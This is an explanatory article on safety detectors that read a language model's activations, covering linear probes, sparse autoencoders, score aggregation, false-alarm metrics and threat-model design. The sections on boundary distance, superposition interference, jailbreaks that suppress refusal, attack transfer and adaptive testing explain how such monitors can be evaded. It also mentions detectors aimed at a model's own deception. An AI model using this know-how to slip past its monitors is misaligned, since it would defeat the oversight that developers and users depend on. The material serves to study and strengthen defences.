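# How well safety detectors that read a language model's internal features withstand attempts to evade them

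## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

A safety detector for a language model is a classifier that flags unsafe inputs, outputs or behaviour. The familiar kind classifies the text of the user's request, the model's reply or both. Another kind classifies activations, the numbers that the language model computes while processing that text. The model that produces the activations is called the monitored model. People can disguise a harmful request by translating it, encoding it or placing it in a story, but the model still has to interpret the request before it can answer, so its activations may contain signs of harm that are hard to detect in the text. Tests are needed to show how well this works when people deliberately try to avoid detection.

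### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can take up what the surrounding words imply about money or rivers. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add to the vector and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step like this, leaving out a rescaling operation for simplicity:

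h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The activation at layer ℓ is the original token vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most detectors read from it. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each activation typically holds between 3,000 and 8,000 numbers, according to *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026). Each token has its own vector, so a ten-token question produces ten vectors at every layer.

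A single entry in the activation vector rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Models sometimes encode a concept as a direction instead, so that activations from texts involving the concept lie further along that direction than activations from other texts. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found this way may be only one of several internal representations of the same concept. A detector can use such a direction as a signal, but the direction doesn't fully describe how the model represents harm.

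Reading activations takes little extra computation because the monitored model has to compute them anyway in order to answer. A separate language model that checks the same text needs its own full computation. Anthropic's text-based system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model it protected. The company's later design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), includes a detector that reads activations. For a monitored model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, they count about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token to read every layer, while a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many. Rozenfeld and colleagues timed a detector that needs somewhat more computation and found that it added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 their model needed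 for each token. Only whoever runs the monitored model can read its activations, so a customer who sends text to someone else's model and gets text back cannot build such a detector.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and the simplest one is linear. It holds one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. For a token with activation x,

score = w·x + b

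where w·x means: multiply each entry of x by the matching weight and add up the products. Take activations of three numbers instead of four thousand, with w = (1, −0.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5. A token with activation (2, 1, 0) scores 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1. A second token, (0, 2, 1), scores −1, and a third, (3, 0, 1), scores 3. The average over the three tokens is 1. If the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm, is 0.5, the detector flags this text. Many implementations also pass the result through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, but this leaves the order of the scores as it was.

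To find the weights, the developer runs labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the monitored model, stores the activations and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. Logistic regression finds this direction by adjusting w and b until the predicted labels fit the true ones as well as possible. The difference-of-means method needs no fitting and sets w to the average activation of the harmful examples minus the average activation of the harmless ones. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while difference-of-means was better at detecting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. They attribute this difference partly to the data,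 so a developer probably has to try both methods.

Detectors also differ in which layers they read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest). The Anthropic design instead joins the activations of all layers into one long vector.

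### Combining the token scores

A probe scores each token, but the decision is about the whole text, so the rule for combining those scores into one can matter as much as the probe.

Suppose a detector scores each token in a 1,000-token text and flags the text if the combined score is above 0. The 20 tokens of a harmful passage score 4 each, and the other 980 score −1 each. If the detector takes the mean, the combined score is (80 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.9, so it doesn't flag the text. If it takes the maximum, the combined score is 4, so it does. With only 20 tokens of padding around the same passage, the mean would be 1.5, and the detector would flag the text with either method.

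Cunningham, Peng and colleagues met this problem in earlier work at Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they report that a probe that averaged over the context did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) met it at Google DeepMind. In the tests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed nearly every attack buried in a very long one. Training on long texts is one remedy, but it raised their training cost 22-fold, which gave them a reason to look for combining rules that work on long texts after training on short ones.

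A single stray token can trigger a false alarm in a probe that uses the maximum token score, and this is more likely in longer texts. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 10% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost always would. Real token scores are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but some of the maximum-based probes that Kramár and colleagues tried did flag a large share of long harmless prompts.

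Several designs fall between the mean and the maximum. One takes the mean over a short sliding window and then the maximum over all windows. With a window of ten tokens, the 20-token passage above still scores 4, whereas a single token scoring 4 among tokens scoring −1 gives only (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an exponential moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score and half the previous average, and took the highest value it reached. The average needs only one stored number, so a detector can update it while the model is still writing. An attention probe learns the weights of the average from the activations. It behaves like a mean when the weights are equal and like a maximum when one token takes nearly all the weight.

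The best rule depends on the property being detected. A text is harmful if any passage in it gives instructions for an attack, but whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole of it. For detecting high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, mean and softmax probes. A softmax probe takes an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. Taking the maximum came close to these results only on a set of medical transcripts, and reading only the last token did consistently badly.

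### Sparse autoencoders and what can be built on them

A linear probe's direction comes from the developer's labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It is a second, separately trained network that re-expresses an activation as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoding step computes, for each dictionary entry i,

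fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

and the decoding step rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = d₀ + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ, the constants cᵢ and the offset d₀ are all learned. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes having many or strongly active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry is an SAE feature. To label a feature, people or another language model read the texts on which it is most active. One well-known feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

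The largest dictionary in that study had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a detector that uses only the features cannot use up to 35% of it.

The simplest detector to build on an SAE monitors a single named feature and raises an alarm when its value passes a threshold. The encoding equation shows that such a feature is a linear probe with its negative scores set to zero. If a feature had the weights of the three-number probe above, its value would be 1 on the first token and 0 on the second, where the probe's score was −1. The feature differs from the probe in where its direction comes from and in having a label that somebody attached to it. Templeton and colleagues found features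 related to deception, security flaws in code and dangerous content, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from their existence, since a model can represent lying without lying. A feature that responds to a topic will also respond to harmless discussion of it.

A developer can instead train a classifier over many features at once. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained one to detect requests about biological weapons. They used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The inputs were either each feature's value at the last token or its maximum over the prompt. They also showed a small decision tree that used three features related to dangerous pathogens. It was easy to read, but trees of this type were less accurate than the regression.

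The third option is to combine several concepts with logical rules. The most developed example is GAVEL, whose concepts include "create content", "threaten" and "payment tools". Its phishing rule fires if the monitored model is creating content and at least one of three other concepts appears: telling someone to click or enter something, telling someone to provide something, or personal information. Each concept is innocent by itself, so the rule requires a combination. The concepts do not have to appear on the same token, because in the published tests GAVEL usually counted a concept as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. GAVEL detects concepts with a small trained network that reads the outputs of attention modules. It does not use an SAE, although Rozenfeld and colleagues name SAEs as a possible substitute.

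### Counting hits and false alarms

Take a made-up test with 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1%. Even at that rate, 100 of the 180 alarms in this test are false, and harmful cases are much rarer in real traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 80 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

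A detector's false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts it is tested on. One version of GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the conversations in one public collection and 0.8% in another.

Lowering the threshold can raise recall, but it can also raise more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two harmful texts score 3 and 1, and three harmless ones score 2, 0 and −1. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 1.5 catches one of the two harmful texts and flags one of the three harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 2.5 removes the false alarm without changing recall or AUROC.

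AUROC can therefore make a detector look better than it is at low false positive rates. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but at a false positive rate of 1% their best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes cases in the test sets. The best language model they compared it with found 55%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues addressed this problem with a variant of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates.

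Developers usually set a detector's threshold on harmless data held out from training. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, sets it so that at most 5% of harmless validation prompts raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. A threshold chosen in one setting does not transfer well to others. Bajwa and Poesio point out that thresholds are not comparable between their two kinds of probe, or between data that resembles the training set and data that doesn't.

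### Who uses them

Google DeepMind reports that work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, to detect misuse for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious exchanges to a detector that uses more compute. Anthropic ran that system on production traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored live conversations without acting on them. Most of the other evidence comes from research on open models, where outsiders can read the activations.

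### Three sources of failure

A detector of this kind can miss a harmful conversation for quite different reasons.

Ordinary variation in prompts is the most common challenge for these detectors. Users who aren't trying to evade detection write longer prompts than the training set contained, switch languages or spread a request over several turns. The shift from short prompts to long ones in the Gemini work is an example.

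Some people write inputs to evade detection, and they can keep trying variations until one works, so a detector's average performance on varied data may be a poor guide to its performance against them. Kramár and colleagues found that better combining rules helped with long prompts, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adversaries who adapt to the defence. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues state a similar limit. Their harmful test examples included prompts that people had written against other systems, without knowing about the probes or having access to them.

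The monitored model may also change while the inputs stay the same. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and further training can change those activations. If an update changed the first token's activation in the three-number example from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2), the token's score would fall from 1 to 0 for the same text. For this reason, GAVEL's concept classifier needs to be retrained on each model's activations, although its rules and example texts can be reused across models.

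In all three cases, a tester sees only a harmful conversation with a low score. The tester can tell the cases apart by changing one factor at a time. Running the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model isolates the effect of the update. Comparing disguised requests with plain ones of the same length and language, on a single version, isolates the effect of the disguise.

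## Why an internal reading can be shifted, and why it sometimes persists

A linear probe divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary and flags any text whose activation falls on one side. The distance between a harmful text's activation and that boundary roughly indicates how easily a change to the text could keep it from being flagged.

### The distance to a probe's boundary

Subtract the threshold from the constant b, so that the probe raises an alarm whenever the score s = w·x + b is above 0. If the activation shifts from x to x + δ, the new score is

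w·(x + δ) + b = s + w·δ

The change, w·δ, equals ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where ‖ ‖ stands for length and θ is the angle between the shift and w. The score reaches 0 when w·δ = −s. The shortest shift that does this points straight against w, where cos θ is −1, and its length is

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

For the three-number probe, w = (1, −0.5, 0.5) has a length of about 1.22, and subtracting the threshold of 0.5 turns b into −1. The token with activation (2, 1, 0) then scores 0.5 above the boundary, so its distance from the boundary is 0.5 / 1.22, or 0.41, which is 18% of the activation's length. If w instead has length 1, the activation has length 100 and the score is 3 above the boundary, a shift of 3% of the activation's length is enough to reach the boundary.

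The division by ‖w‖ matters when comparing detectors. Multiplying w and b by 10 makes every score ten times larger but doesn't change any decision or distance, so a high score doesn't mean that an alarm is hard to suppress. The same formula applies to a single SAE feature, with the feature's encoder weights in place of w.

Shifts in other directions have much less effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a shift of length 3 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 3/√4,096, or 0.05. A random shift would have to be about 190 long, nearly twice the length of the activation, to change the score by 3. A probe can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still be sensitive to a small shift in one particular direction, so tests with random noise are a poor measure of its worst-case performance.

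The 3% figure can also be misleading, because much of an activation's length may come from components that all texts share. Comparing the shift with the gap between harmful and harmless texts is more informative. If harmful texts typically score 3 above the boundary and harmless ones 3 below, the groups are 6 apart along w, so a shift of 3 covers half the gap.

An adversary can control activations only through text. Some activations can't be produced by any text, and replacing a single word changes an activation in many directions at once. The request also has to stay harmful, and the monitored model has to understand it well enough to give a useful answer. There may be no text that meets all these conditions and whose activations fall just across the boundary. But the adversary isn't limited to small changes. Rewriting a whole request can shift its activations by far more than 3%, so even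 a large distance from the boundary doesn't guarantee safety.

The calculation also depends on how the detector combines token scores. If it takes the mean, the formula applies to the average activation over the text. If it takes the maximum, every token has to score below the boundary for the text to pass.

### Superposition and interference

The distance formula doesn't explain why a change of wording unrelated to harm would move an activation along w. One possible reason is the way networks store concepts.

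Language models appear to represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call it superposition when a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to fit in the extra concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One network had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

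The price is interference. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1 and each multiplied by the strength aᵢ with which its concept is active. Reading off concept 1 by projecting the activation onto v₁ gives

v₁·x = a₁ + a₂(v₁·v₂) + a₃(v₁·v₃) + …

The first term is the wanted value, and the others are interference, which would be zero if the directions were at right angles. The interference stays small on ordinary text because most concepts are inactive and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Networks can also learn to suppress weak readings, for example by adding a negative constant before a ReLU.

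For example, a harm-related concept might be active at 2 while forty unrelated concepts are active at 1 each. If each of the forty overlaps with the harm-related concept by −0.05, their combined interference is 40 × 1 × (−0.05) = −2, and the reading is 0, even though each one shifts it by only 0.05. If the overlaps had the same size but random signs, they would mostly cancel each other, leaving interference of typically about 0.3 in either direction. It therefore takes an unusual combination of concepts to cancel the reading, but an adversary, unlike an ordinary user, has a reason to look for one.

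In this example the harm-related concept is still active at 2. Only the projection onto its direction has fallen to 0.

### Evidence that interference causes vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability by changing their toy networks' inputs in the most damaging way, by up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability relative to a network without superposition more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of concepts stored per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks, and noted that such failures have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

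Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments with toy networks that stored up to 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the networks stored concepts as pairs of opposite directions. The paper also tested the reverse direction, using adversarial training, which mixes deliberately disturbed examples into the training data. This reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between concepts was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

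They then turned to ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Nobody can count the concepts in a network of that size, so they used how well an SAE could reconstruct its activations as a proxy. Networks with stronger adversarial training had activations that were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active SAE features, which fits the idea that these networks had less superposition. Adversarial training might instead have simplified the activations in some other way, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of one. Disturbed images also activated more SAE features than clean ones. The stronger of two attacks raised the average number at the last stage from 126 to 351, while the weaker one barely changed it.

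They could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to measure its effect on robustness. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer by narrowing the layer just before the output, which forced the network to fit its classes into fewer dimensions.

The experiments started with an artificial task in which the correct answer could be recalculated after every change to the input. An attempt succeeded only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. (Tests of safety detectors need a similar rule, because rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one is not an evasion.) When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network placed the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

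In image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions better predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than its starting point and target when the layer was narrower. On a set of images with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On a set with 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. The narrowest ten-class networks were also much less accurate on clean images, at 59% against 89%, which might have confounded the comparison. But a second type of network, whose accuracy depended less on the layer's width, showed the same increase in interference as the layer narrowed.

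These correlations show that attacks follow the pattern of interference when there is a lot of it, but not that removing interference would make an image classifier robust. Attacks still succeeded in the wider networks, where interference explained little of the attacks' structure. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not necessary.

Superposition is one of several proposed explanations for why small changes to an input can mislead a network. Another is that networks behave almost linearly, so many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. A third is that networks learn to rely on patterns in the training data that predict the right label but are easily disturbed. Others concern the shape of decision boundaries and the general properties of high-dimensional spaces. Most of these explanations are compatible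 with superposition, and several causes may operate in the same network.

None of these experiments involved a language model or a safety detector. They make it plausible that unrelated content could lower a harm reading through interference. But a tester who sees a low score can't assume interference caused it, because the probe may have learned to recognise something other than harm.

Stevinson and colleagues made attacks on one toy network and tried them on another, trained on similar data from a different random starting point. When the data left the arrangement of concepts mostly free, 5% of the attacks also worked on the second network, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on both. If large models trained on similar text also end up with similar arrangements, an adversary could learn something about a private model from a public one, so keeping a model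 private may not fully protect its detector.

### What a robustness certificate proves

Experiments can only show that a classifier withstood the attacks that were tried. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a particular input, no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's decision, even if the change comes from an attack nobody has thought of yet.

For a linear classifier the proof is short, and it is the distance formula again. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derived certificates for image classifiers with two steps. First, a matrix W condenses the pixels into a smaller number of components. Then a linear classifier with weights u reads those components. Together, the two steps multiply the pixels by a single set of weights, Wᵀu. If m is the margin by which the classifier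 gets the image right, no change shorter than

m / ‖Wᵀu‖

can alter its decision. If the rule instead limits how much each pixel may change, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weights.

If we treat the three-number probe as a classifier of three-pixel images, with combined weights (1, −0.5, 0.5) and a margin of 0.5, the certificate covers any change with a total length below 0.41, or any change that alters each pixel by less than 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. With weights of (1, 0, 0) and the same margin, both limits would rise to 0.5. This is the argument for sparse components, which each depend on only a few pixels and so give an adversary fewer pixels to exploit. The benefit depends on keeping the margin, and Steunou and colleagues point out that sparsity alone doesn't preserve it.

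Experiments on handwritten digits and on greyscale pictures of airplanes and frogs tested whether sparse components withstand attacks better than ordinary ones. On the digits, when a simple attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, accuracy was still about 70% with sparse components but close to chance with ordinary ones. These results support the idea that sparsity helps, but the proof's exact certificates didn't apply to these classifiers because they had a small non-linear network after the components.

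One could calculate the same kind of certificate for a linear probe on a language model, proving that no shift of the activation below a certain length can suppress the alarm. That might be useful against rounding errors, but it would offer little assurance against rewritten text, because many non-linear layers lie between the words and the probe. A certificate for the text would need a limit on how far those layers can move the activation when the words change. Steunou and colleagues give a bound for non-linear classifiers, based on how much the output can change when the input changes, but it is more conservative than the exact result. Over dozens of layers, such a bound could easily become too loose to be useful.

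A small change is also harder to define for text than for images. An image in which each pixel differs slightly still shows the same object, so it makes sense to require the same decision for all such images. Translating a harmful request changes every word but keeps the harm. Adding "how to prevent" to a short request changes little, yet may make it harmless. A certificate that guarantees the same decision for up to a fixed number of changed words would not cover the translation, and it would require the same decision after "how to prevent" was added, even if the request had become harmless.

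The result about sparse components doesn't apply to SAEs either. Each component in the image classifiers depends on only a few inputs, while an SAE feature can depend on every number in the activation. SAEs are called sparse because only a few features are active at a time. SAE features also have stability problems of their own.

### Signals that outlast a jailbreak

Most known jailbreaks are designed to stop the model from refusing, not to shift a detector's reading, and they can succeed without shifting it.

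Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the end of the whole input, after the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled harmful requests that it refused, but at the end of the input they resembled harmless requests that it accepted. So the first position mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the second whether the model would refuse.

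To check that the first signal represented harmfulness, the researchers asked the models whether various harmless requests could cause harm. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction pushed the answers towards yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to leave the answers at no. They also found that certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. Depending on the jailbreak, a detector built on the harmfulness signal did about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate text-based detector with 8 billion parameters.

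*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) measured how useful such signals are for detection across seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The detector reads the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, at the end of the input. It measures how far each output is from its usual value on harmless text, then averages the largest differences. It needs labelled examples to choose the heads and the threshold, but it has no trained weights.

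They report macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the harmful class and one for the harmless class. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. For the harmful class, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.33 on a test set that is half harmful. For comparison, they also scored each model's refusals, counting each refusal as an alarm.

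| Monitored model | Jailbreak collection | Model's own refusals | Detector of Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | SALAD-Bench | 0.270 | 0.976 |
| Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak | 0.483 | 0.907 |
| Llama-3-8B | SALAD-Bench | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Llama-2-7B | SALAD-Bench | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| Llama-2-7B | WildJailbreak | 0.885 | 0.880 |

In the first two rows, refusals were nearly useless as a warning, but the activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well. The signal was much weaker in Llama-2-7B, where the detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on WildJailbreak. WildGuard, a detector that reads only the text, also matched these results, scoring 0.970 on SALAD-Bench and 0.978 on WildJailbreak.

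False alarms are a bigger concern. When reading Llama-3-8B, the detector wrongly flagged 58.2% of a collection of harmless prompts that safety systems often mistake for harmful ones. The model's own refusals and two other methods that need no training did worse, but the result suggests that part of what persists is a response to alarming topics or wording. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal and harmfulness are separate, so the detector's use of a refusal direction to measure activations may contribute to the problem.

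*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examines this mixture in diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked text over several rounds. Its detector reads the activations at the positions where the answer will appear. Harmful requests that the model complied with had a median score of 0.9984, while harmless requests that it refused had a median of 0.0079, so the detector was clearly not just predicting refusals. But one in ten of the refused harmless requests scored above about 0.92, so information about refusal seems to have affected some of the scores.

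Some kinds of jailbreak lower the model's internal harm signal while it reads the prompt, according to *HARC* (2026), a proposal for making refusals more robust. The signal returns while the model writes its answer, although with one kind it reaches only a moderate level. A detector that also checks the signal during the answer therefore has a second chance to catch a request it missed in the prompt.

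Some of the signal will probably persist, because an adversary who removed all information about what the request asks for would also lose the answer. But Yin and colleagues took their jailbreaks from existing collections, whose writers had no reason to evade this detector. The results show that defeating refusal often leaves a readable signal, but not that the signal would survive an adversary who was trying to remove it. Kramár and colleagues' experience with adaptive adversaries at Google DeepMind is a reason to doubt that it would.

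A detector can miss information that the model still represents. In the example with forty concepts, the probe read 0 even though the model represented the harmful concept at full strength. A second probe that read another layer or a different direction might have found it.

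## Stating what the detector must withstand and counting its failures

An experiment can't settle whether a detector is "robust to jailbreaks" unless the developer has stated which attacks it must withstand. If someone gets one harmful request past it after a month of trying, the developer and a critic can disagree about whether the claim covered that much effort. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences of machine-learning systems, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask developers to state a threat model, the assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

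### A claim that a test can contradict

A testable claim about a safety detector might read:

> A person with no relevant expertise and less than $30,000 wants help attacking computer systems. They know how the detector works but not its weights or threshold. They can see when the system blocks a reply, and they can make up to 100 attempts at each request. They will get harmful help without being flagged on at most 5% of the requests in the test set, when the threshold is set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

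The harm determines which requests belong in the test set. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, suggests deriving the harm from a company's existing rules, so that "users are not allowed to use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so". The person in the example comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a structured argument that a hypothetical AI assistant is safe enough to release. In that paper, experts on the threat write requests that represent the ways such a person could cause harm. A random list of harmful questions would be a poor substitute, since a detector could catch nearly all of them and still miss the few that matter most.

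The adversary may be someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in outside content, such as a web page, that the model reads while working. The user is then the victim, so banning their account would punish the wrong person. The attacker usually can't see the model's replies or rephrase the text during a conversation, but the same text may reach thousands of conversations.

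If the detector is supposed to catch deception by the monitored model, the adversary is the model itself. This makes it hard to say what counts as one attempt, and the tester must assume that the model behaves the same way during the test as it would in use. Clymer and colleagues list that assumption among the claims their safety case needs, even though their adversary is a person.

A test can refute a claim about a detector only if it stays within the claim's terms. If the claim covers 100 attempts and an attacker first succeeds on the 5,000th, the result is useful but doesn't refute the claim. Because this makes narrow claims easy to defend, readers should check that a claim's terms resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

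### What the adversary knows

Carlini and colleagues recommend following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the adversary knows the detector's whole design and to let security depend on a small secret such as a key. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. A probe's weights don't make a good secret, because anyone who can train another probe on the same model is likely to find a similar direction, and retraining the original probe after a leak would probably produce a similar one again.

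Some testers go further and give themselves advantages that a real adversary wouldn't have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends this because real adversaries may put in much more effort than a test team can. The team might have full knowledge of the safeguards, or the developer might loosen the detector's thresholds. Loosened thresholds produce a higher miss rate than the detector would have in use against the same inputs, so the report has to give both the test thresholds and the ones in use.

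### What makes a test adaptive

A fixed test uses examples made without any feedback from the detector. In an adaptive test, the adversary uses the detector, or a stand-in for it, while making the examples. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. The paper's own detector depends on a secret key, so the definition covers a family of detectors {Dₖ}, one for each possible key k. A method of constructing attacks is adaptive to this family if it queries at least one member and the returned score or decision affects which attack it produces or keeps. It is non-adaptive if no member's output affects the construction. For a detector without a key, a second probe trained in the same way can take the place of the other family members.

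Under this definition, someone who checks ten old jailbreaks against a copy of the detector and picks the best one is adaptive, but someone who rewrites a request each time the model refuses is not, because they are responding to the model rather than the detector. The same jailbreak can therefore appear in both adaptive and non-adaptive tests, and a reader can't tell which kind of test was run from the examples alone.

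The distinction comes from research on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed that ten detection methods failed against attackers who took them into account. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences that had already undergone adaptive tests. Those thirteen defences also show a problem with the definition. A single query is enough to make a test adaptive, so calling a test adaptive doesn't show how hard the testers tried to get past the defence.

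According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack has to be constructed after the developer has completely specified the defence. If the developer then retrains the probe to fix the failures the attack found, the old attack examples are a fixed test of the new probe, no longer an adaptive attack.

Papers do not always use the usual names for levels of access in the same way. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses "no-box" for an adversary with no knowledge and no direct access, while Aremu and colleagues use it for one who knows nearly everything.

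| Term | Used by | What the adversary knows | What the adversary can query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| No-box | Aremu and colleagues | The detection method, but not the key | A stand-in detector of their own |
| Black-box | Aremu and colleagues | The detection method, but not the key | The deployed detector |
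| Black-box | Carlini and colleagues | Nothing about the model's internals | Varies, for example a limited number of queries |
| White-box | Carlini and colleagues | Everything, including the weights | An exact copy |

If a detector is public and has no key, the adversary's stand-in is an exact copy of it, and the no-box setting of Aremu and colleagues offers no protection. The developer's response to an alarm also affects the adversary's level of access. Aremu and colleagues assume that the detector works silently, so users never learn its decisions. If the system instead blocks every flagged reply, users can often infer those decisions, which unintentionally gives them a form of black-box access.

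### When a bypass counts

Disguising a harmful request can make it harmless. For example, an attacker might wrap a request for attack code in so much fiction that the model replies with a harmless story. A bypass should therefore count only if the model's reply gives the harmful help originally requested.

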